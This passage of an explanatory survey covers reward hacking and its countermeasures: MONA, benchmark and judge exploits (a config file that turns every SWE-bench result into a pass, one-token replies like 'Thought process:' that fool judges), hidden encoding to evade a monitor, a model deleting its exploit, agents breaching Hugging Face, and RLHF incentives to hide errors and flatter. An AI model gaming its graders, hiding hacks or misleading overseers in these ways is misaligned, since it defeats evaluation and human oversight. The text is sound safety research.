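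Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them enough alone. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about an action's consequences.

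The MONA paper tests its method in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass.

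For example, suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for writing valid tests, whether they are easy or thorough, and its code then earns 1 on easy tests but only 0.4 on thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 2 and 1.4, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so a little extra approval for thorough tests is enough to make it favour them. In the experiment, the MONA model had a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did much better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

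In the second environment, the same kind of language model reviews loan applications in two steps. The applicant's nationality affects how the loan performs, and a monitor checks the model's notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode the nationality in its notes and use it for the decision. The third environment is a grid world in which the agent should score with one block, but can obstruct a camera and then score twice. Ordinary training taught the agent to do this too. MONA did not produce the hack in either environment.

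More accurate approval gave better policies, though even noisy approval could work well. An overseer should avoid basing approval on what happened after the action. If the overseer waits to see which tests lead to high scores and then approves of those, the score for writing the tests includes the later reward, and the model can learn to write easy tests again. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking can return this way.

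MONA doesn't stop an agent from hacking in a single step, such as giving a user a flattering answer. It also removes only the incentive that this training would create, so a model that had learned in earlier training to pursue high scores could still set up a hack.

The main drawback is weaker performance. An agent trained this way won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see, even excellent ones. AlphaGo's Move 37 at first looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, which they thought could do only limited harm.

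Views differ on how capable such systems could be. Cohen argued in 2022 that an agent trained on people's estimates of how good its actions are would do whatever a person thought most promising, and that an imitator could do about as well by copying someone who considered each option before acting. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA agents could still be strongly superhuman. The overseer can use prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects to judge an action, which is far more effort than anyone could put into that judgment while carrying out the task.

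## Can automatic graders be hardened against exploitation?

MONA and decoupled approval change how training uses a score but not the grader that computes it, so a model can still get a full score in a single step by tampering with a test. Developers can also try to fix the grader itself. How well this works depends partly on the type of grader, because test suites, reward models and language-model judges make different kinds of error.

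### Test suites

A test suite checks a finite number of cases. If a function is supposed to sort any list but the suite tries only ten, a program that stores those ten answers will pass. The developer can reduce this problem fairly easily by keeping the lists secret or generating new ones each time.

A more serious weakness is that a test suite is itself a program, and it often runs in the same place as the agent's code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. SWE-bench applies the agent's changes inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) and then runs its tests there. It restores its own test files first but leaves any new files the agent has created. The testing software automatically loads one kind of configuration file,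 and nine lines in such a file are enough to change every result to a pass. Better tests wouldn't prevent this, because it is reward tampering.

To find out how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws and write an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions that a model would have during the test. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. In the team's earlier audit of eight benchmarks, its exploit agent scored 100 percent on five, roughly 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld, also without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

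BenchJack found 219 flaws. Most of the successful exploits worked because the agent and the grader shared an environment or because the grader trusted output the agent could have altered. Others worked because the agent could reach the reference answers or because the grader ran code the agent had supplied. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the difference matters for deciding what to fix. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 flaws that affect one task each can inflate a score by at most 10 percentage points, while one flaw that affects every task can raise it from 0 to 100.

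These audits show what an attacker who has read the grader's code can achieve, not how often models exploit graders unprompted. They also cover benchmarks rather than the environments companies use to train their models. But developers train on the same kind of tests, and a model can find an exploit during a long training run without reading any code.

### Reward models and language-model judges

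A reward model learns its scores from examples, so nobody can find its errors by reading its code. In their survey, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University attribute these errors to compression. Human judgements depend on many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a reward model reduces them to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument score the same, training does not favour the proof and will tend to produce whichever is easier to write. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such errors showed up as a gold score that rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

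A language model that acts as judge can have much stranger failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered them by accident when a training run collapsed. The judge had a task that looked easy. Given a question and a reference answer, it had to decide whether the policy's response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy had learned to write only "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking this as correct.

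The researchers then tried ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
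| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures can't be carried over to current models. The gap between ordinary accuracy and robustness is more likely to last. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who checked only this would have thought it an excellent judge. Such a check uses answers from a model that is trying to solve the problem, so hardly any of them are lone colons, but a policy in training will produce as many lone colons as the judge rewards.

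Larger judges weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good agreement and few false acceptances, but false acceptances rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues have only a preliminary hypothesis about why.

### How often do current models exploit their graders?

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their graders in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100 percent on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

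Hacking also makes a model's capability hard to measure, because the score depends on how the evaluator counts runs that cheat. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley recount that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fixes in each project's history. The score drops to about 61 percent if those answers count as failures, or to about 77 percent if the evaluator excludes those tasks.

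The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports Gray Swan's rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also had among the highest rates.

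These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, and they suggest that a developer can do a lot to lower the rate. But a rate of 0.8 percent doesn't establish that a model is robust, for several reasons.

A small number of scenarios limits what a test can show. Suppose a model hacked in none of 25 scenarios drawn at random from all the situations it might face. At the 95 percent confidence level, it could still hack in up to 11 percent of those situations. Real scenarios aren't a random sample, because researchers build them around exploits they already know about. Researchers also count only the hacks they notice, and Anthropic has documented a case in which its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after running it.

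A model can also get a good safety score by mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text that language models can play. The relevant worlds each have a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers want. In one of them, the agent may step on a tile that shuts it down, and it should not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When it was shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. The same model might have behaved differently with a clearer label.

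Finally, a low rate of hacking can rise quickly with further training. In an experiment from December 2025, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained on programming problems whose tests ran inside a function with a known name. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one such answer every four steps. This was enough for the model to learn the exploit within 80 to 100 steps in every run, and by the end of training it hacked on 79 percent of the evaluation problems. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

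### Training a judge on its own failures

A judge that accepts empty responses such as "Thought process:" can be trained to reject them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1 percent of the time on average and 2.9 percent in the worst case. It still agreed closely with human graders, so it hadn't simply become stricter overall.

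The adversarial examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same starting model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, already averaged 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. But its worst case was 11.5 percent. The 20,000 adversarial examples helped most with the worst case, which matters because a policy will learn to exploit it during training.

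The researchers kept all ten test responses out of the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the test responses were still much like the training examples. An exploit at the end of an answer, such as a show of checking one's own work, would be a different kind of trick, which the researchers leave to future work. The tests also used fixed phrases, while a policy keeps searching for new ones, and these aren't hard to find. A simple search for expressions similar to "Thought process:" turned up "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted 16 percent of the time on one set of questions.

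The same idea can be automated for reward models. Beigi and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues at Berkeley, train a "hacker" policy to find the spurious correlations a reward model has learned.

Asking the judge more than once is less promising. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. This cut the average false acceptance rate from 51 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B on general questions, but raised it from 13 to 88 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on primary-school mathematics. Because they changed the prompt and the voting together, the effect of each is unclear. Voting alone makes errors rarer if the judge makes them less than half the time, and more common if it makes them more than half the time. If a judge accepts a phrase 10 percent of the time, a majority of five independent votes accepts it less than 1 percent of the time, but if the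 judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the majority accepts it 99 percent of the time.

An ensemble of different judges should do better, because they tend to wrongly accept different responses. If GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet all had to accept a response before it earned a reward, the ensemble's rate of false acceptances could be no higher than the lowest of the three. As a rough estimate from the published figures, this would keep the rate for all ten responses at or below 1.4 percent on competition mathematics, even though Claude 4 Sonnet alone accepted a blank space 56 percent of the time. On primary-school mathematics the upper limit would be 15 percent, because each of the three accepted a lone colon at least that often.

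Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more correct answers. If each of three judges wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct answers, independently of the others, the ensemble would reject 14 percent of them. Training also reinforces responses that fool all the judges at once, so an ensemble will protect less well than a calculation with independent errors suggests.

Changing the judge's task sometimes works better than changing the judge. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that Qwen2.5-72B only compared the response with the reference answer, its false acceptance rate on primary-school mathematics fell from 88 percent to zero. On open-ended reasoning, where a judge often needs to know the question, the rate fell only from 62 to 50 percent.

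### Changing the search or repairing the environment

Instead of changing the grader, a developer might get the agent to explore more, hoping it finds the intended solution before the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by training four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in some of their text worlds. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, without the gap between them that hacking produces.

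In a world called Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track, and it gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned the two largest an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training in this world, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Completing laps therefore earned almost the same observed reward as stepping back and forth, which the smaller models found first.

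The researchers tried giving credit to individual steps instead of whole runs, prompting the model to consider unexplored areas, letting it see more of its own history, and rewarding it for less predictable choices. None of these prevented the exploits. In an environment where a shortcut loses points only while a supervisor is present, the model given the exploration prompt still settled on the shortcut, only later. A stronger reward for unpredictability made the model write nonsense.

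The prompts in these worlds deliberately left out what the task was, so "hacking" is a slightly harsh word for some of this behaviour. When Çağatan and Zhao added one sentence telling an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. That is still less than half of what the Thinking model scored without that instruction.

For Boat Race, repairing the reward looks easier than repairing the search. A potential-based reward, like the one described for CoastRunners, would make stepping back and forth worthless. For larger environments, the best evidence on repairs comes from BenchJack. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks against the exploit BenchJack had found, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But once BenchJack could look for new exploits, the patches cut the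 share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

The four benchmarks that held up shared features such as strong isolation between agent and grader, and scoring that parses the agent's output in a fixed format. Two more rounds of patching cut the share of hackable tasks to below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Patches were easy to get around on benchmarks where the agent and the grader ran in the same process. Those benchmarks need a new design that puts the grader out of the agent's reach.

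Developers should also look for tasks that the agent can't solve honestly. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO, as did the Qwen3-4B experiment. This training method samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 hacks the tests and gets a reward of 1. If the other 15 fail, the hack is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If 12 of the others succeed honestly, the hack is only 0.5 above, and the 12 honest solutions get the same reinforcement as the hack. The hack therefore gets about eight times as much reinforcement when the problem is too hard for the model.

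When a task is impossible, hacking is the only way to earn any reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Some of the agents apparently lacked files they needed for their tasks.

One suggested remedy is to let the agent appeal. It could stop, report that the task is impossible, attach evidence that can be checked independently, and state the probability $p$ that the appeal will succeed. To discourage false appeals, training would subtract $(p-o)^2$ from the reward, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent loses least on average by reporting its real estimate. If an appeal has a 20 percent chance of success, for example, the agent loses an average of 0.16 by reporting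 0.2, but 0.65 by reporting 0.9. A developer would also need to plant some impossible tasks to check that the agent appeals when it should.

### Penalties and screening

When developers can't repair a grader, they can add a monitor that looks for hacking. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B used a monitor's verdicts in two ways. One was a penalty, which subtracted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns. The other was screening, which left flagged answers out of the training update.

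A perfect monitor, which had each answer's results on the real tests, kept hacking at about zero with the penalty and at 0.9 percent with screening. The models also solved more problems than models trained without a loophole, which the researchers hadn't expected. The remaining hacking under screening probably came from answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The monitor didn't flag these answers, so they still received full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests.

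With imperfect monitors, penalties were clearly better at preventing hacks. A simple calculation helps explain this. Let $q$ be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest answers it flags by mistake, and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If a successful answer earns 1 and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns $1-Pq$ on average and an honest attempt earns $s-Pf$. Honesty pays better when

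$$P(q-f) > 1-s.$$

With $P=1$, $q=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, this holds only for problems the model can solve more than one time in five. On harder problems, hacking still has the higher expected reward unless the developer raises the penalty. Screening makes hacks rarer in the training data, but those that get through keep their full reward of 1, so they always look better than honest attempts.

The experiments fit this fairly well. One imperfect monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It prevented hacking in all three runs when used for the penalty, but one run learned to hack when it was used for screening. Another monitor, a language-model judge, caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks but flagged so many honest answers that only about half its verdicts were right. It still offered protection when used for the penalty, but two of three runs learned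 to hack when it was used for screening. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run.

False alarms also do damage. The less accurate the monitor was, the worse the model became at programming. With equally accurate monitors, penalising flagged answers did slightly more damage than screening them out. Penalising a good answer by mistake teaches the model to avoid good code, while the model learns nothing from an answer that is discarded.

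In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In one of them, the model's answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. Misleading comments in the code may also have become more common, though this impression comes from a language model's summary of a few runs. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its hacking instead of stopping.

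There were only three runs per condition, and most either avoided hacking almost entirely or reached hacking rates of 40 percent or more, so small differences between the methods mean little. The researchers also knew which hack to look for. They trained the probe on examples of it and described it in the judge's instructions. Detecting a hack that nobody has seen yet would be harder. They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, but its protection was modest and inconsistent.

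### Does patching ever end?

Some researchers expect repairs to fail in the long run. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* predicts that each fix will shift exploitation to whatever nobody is measuring. An essay from August 2026 adds that people are fixing exploits by hand while optimization pressure grows every year. As agents take on longer tasks in richer environments, they have many more ways to go wrong. The essay argues that automating the repairs would help only for a while, because a policy can try any number of answers and learn from each score, but the grader's knowledge of what people want comes from a limited supply of human judgements.

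Others would answer that a grader doesn't have to be perfect. Training reinforces only answers the policy produces, so a repair helps if it makes an exploit rare enough. A run like the one with Qwen3-4B, with 200 steps of 256 answers each, produces about 51,000 answers. If one answer in 1,000 uses an exploit at first, the run will contain around 51 examples to learn from. If a repair leaves only exploits that one answer in 100,000 would use, the run has a 60 percent chance of containing none.

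This reply is right about any particular run, but a run 100 times as long would be back to 51 examples, and a more capable model might try the remaining exploit far more often from the start. BenchJack's results support both sides. Repairs made quick progress on benchmarks that kept the agent away from the grader, and very little on those that didn't. Even the two benchmarks that reached zero are safe only from the attacker that audited them, a coding agent from 2026, so anyone who reuses them with stronger agents will have to repeat the audit. These two benchmarks could also still reward the wrong thing, since an auditor that looks for ways to score without doing the task won't notice if the task itself is a poor measure of what people want.

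The essay from August 2026 proposes that developers organise grading more like a legal system, which also has to reach verdicts when every participant is fallible and nobody can look up the truth. An ordinary grader would handle most cases and keep an archive of known hacks, much as courts keep precedents. The agent could appeal against the task or the grader. After each task, it would also have to confess any hacks. Accurate confessions would earn a separate reward, so that admitting a hack brought no extra penalty. Disputed cases would go to graders with more computing time.

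The proposal includes random audits for hacks that get past everything else. If audits are the only safeguard, cover one answer in 100 and never make mistakes, the inequality above requires the penalty for a hack on an unsolvable problem to be more than 100 times the reward. Even then, 99 hacks in 100 would earn the full reward, so training could reinforce the habit many times before the first penalty. Audits are more useful for finding new hacks, which developers can add to the archive.

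The essay's author calls all this speculative, and accepts that an exploit could still get through if the agent fooled every grader and left it out of its confession. Higher graders can also be wrong and need to be checked. A human judge sits at the top of the proposed hierarchy, as in a supreme court.

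## What changes when a human gives the reward?

People can often recognise good work even when nobody could write a test for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Raters watched pairs of clips, each clip 1 to 2 seconds long, and usually took 3 to 5 seconds to pick the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its scores while the raters kept comparing new clips. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of work, taught one robot to do backflips. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant backflip.

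OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a less successful case, in which the robot hand mentioned at the start hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it.

### Why raters reward appearances

The raters knew what a grasp was, but they had to judge it from a flat image. Suppose a real attempt to grasp the object succeeds 60 percent of the time, while hovering in front of it looks like a grasp in 90 percent of clips. If raters approve whatever looks like a grasp, hovering gets an average reward of 0.9 and real attempts get 0.6, so training favours hovering.

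More feedback helps with some failures, but it wouldn't have helped with the robot hand. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. Comparisons collected throughout training prevent this sort of exploit because they include the new behaviour. Raters watching new clips of the robot hand would have made the same mistake again.

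Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error, by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. But an illusion, like a corrupt state, produces the same error every time. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for raters to judge.

Raters also can't judge what a clip doesn't show. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching the robot can't see torques. That was reasonable in a simulator, but large torques could wear out a real robot's motors.

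### Inflated and overjustified behaviour

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when raters see only part of what a system does. Let $s$ be everything that happened in a run, $G(s)$ its true return and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. The rater can't tell which of several possible runs produced the observation, so they hold a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about each possibility $s'$. If the training method ignores this and treats the ratings as judgements of the whole run, it learns to maximise

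$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s'),$$

which is how good the run looks.

The rater overestimates a run when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$ and underestimates it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, and define two ways the first can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the truly best policy and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it is worse than the truly best policy, but raters underestimate it less because it spends effort on making a good impression.

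They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults, provided the truly best policy doesn't also look best. Average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent return minus true return. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

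In one of their examples, a software assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which needs them. Installing the drivers always succeeds and earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also set the CUDA installation to discard error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped after installing them, for a total reward of 1, or tried CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of −5.

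Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks a log with no mention of CUDA is equally likely to mean either of these. The rater therefore values such a log at −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it raises the assistant's rating by 2, but it also makes the user worse off by 1. The table gives the averages for this case and for another in which CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time and the rater is 90 percent sure that such a log hides a failure.

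| What the assistant does | True value, trusting rater | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the more trusting rater, training selects the assistant that hides its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The rater would prefer the assistant that logs errors only if they were more than five-sixths sure that an absence of logged errors meant a hidden failure.

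With the suspicious rater, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping produces the log that the rater distrusts. Training therefore selects the assistant that attempts the CUDA installation anyway and logs the failure, which shows that it isn't hiding anything but leaves the user worse off by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare this behavior, called overjustification, to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

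So raters can't protect themselves just by being more suspicious. If CUDA has some chance of working, but less than one in three, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. No level of suspicion leads training to that policy, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to raters. It produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success.

Lang and colleagues tested whether training can correct for what raters can't see. They gave the training method the beliefs of simulated raters in four cases where ordinary training had chosen a bad policy. The modified method found the best policy in three cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the case of the trusting rater above, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant chose to discard error messages,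 so the ratings can't be used to work out what each of these outcomes is worth to the user. With real people, a developer would also have to find out what each rater believes, and Lang and colleagues expect actual human judgement to cause problems at least as bad as those in their model.

### A disputed experiment on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at fooling people. The researchers used two language models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with 3 minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each, and could write their own tests and run the code.

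For the questions, the reward came from a reward model, either one built for this task or a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests for each problem. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
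| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had only two answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that people found more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, but often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

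Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind these figures and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had argued that their reward for programs was realistic because its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's ratings. But rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages it to write programs that pass easy tests, regardless of who reads the programs afterwards.

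Chandna and colleagues don't question the broader claim that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and Lang and colleagues' theorem supports it. It is still uncertain how strongly this incentive affects models in ordinary training, and the experiment can't settle that.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

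The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that look harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on user ratings. The frank answer earns more reward as long as ratings make up less than 40 percent of the total. If two changes would each raise that share from 30 to 38 percent, either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they raise the share to 46 percent, and training starts to favour flattery.

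GPT-4o's users read the whole answer, and many of them liked it. Looking harder would not have revealed anything hidden, as it would have with the robot hand. But a rating given on the spot can't reflect what happens to someone who acts on bad advice a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people could eventually tell that the flattery had harmed them.

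OpenAI failed to catch the problem before release. Small-scale trials seemed to show that users liked the new model, but the trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that training had just begun to reward. A good result was therefore to be expected whether or not the model had improved. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the user trials over the testers. It has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the trials look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

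This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The assessment is still strong evidence that human approval can mislead a developer at a very large scale, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Giving the overseer more information

To avoid such failures, Paul Christiano has proposed that overseers should understand at least as much as the system they judge, a demanding standard often called informed oversight. MONA's step-by-step approval also depends on an overseer with this kind of understanding. A person working alone won't meet the standard when the system knows more than they do, so most proposals have AI help the overseer.

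Asking the system what happened would help the rater most directly. In the CUDA example, a rater who could ask whether the installation had failed, and get a truthful answer, would give hiding errors its true value of 3 and logging them 3.5. But the answer would affect the system's reward, so the system would have the same incentive to mislead the rater as before. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and Lang and colleagues described this problem as unsolved in 2024. Part of the difficulty is translating the model's concepts into ones that people understand.

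Lang and colleagues also mention mixing low-effort ratings based on partial information with a few more laborious ones in which the rater sees everything. In the example with the trusting rater, hiding errors has an apparent value of 4.5 when nobody checks and 3 when somebody does. If the two kinds of rating are averaged, raters would have to inspect more than two-thirds of all runs before logging errors scored higher than hiding them. Inspecting one run in ten would be enough only if each hidden failure they found carried an extra penalty of more than 17.

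Critiques make outputs easier to inspect. A second model reads the output and points out possible flaws, which the overseer checks. This helps when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a program might fail on only one unusual input, and the students in Wen and colleagues' pilot study wrote an average of just 2.4 simple tests per program. A critic that supplied the right input would let them confirm the bug by running the program once.

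How much a critic helps depends on which flaws it finds. If overseers alone accept 48 percent of wrong programs, and a critic exposes 70 percent of wrong programs regardless of which ones the overseers would have accepted, the share of wrong programs accepted falls to about 14 percent. But training would then favour the kinds of mistake that the critic misses. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on helping overseers, including work on critiques, hadn't tested its methods on subtle errors that mislead people.

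### Debate

A critic can also be wrong, and an overseer who can't check its claims may believe it. Debate addresses this by letting the first model reply. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work when a model submits a large change to a piece of software. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes a single step, which calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the software uses a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the code, and whichever model is right about it wins.

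This is efficient because each round narrows the dispute. If each round halves the disputed part of a 100-step argument, the judge has to check only one step after seven rounds. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a person with limited computing power could use this method to judge problems far too complex to work through alone. Their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

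Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to dispute one step, it will pick a true one 99 times in 100 and lose. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in earlier experiments with debate. One solution, from 2024, is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large software change, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

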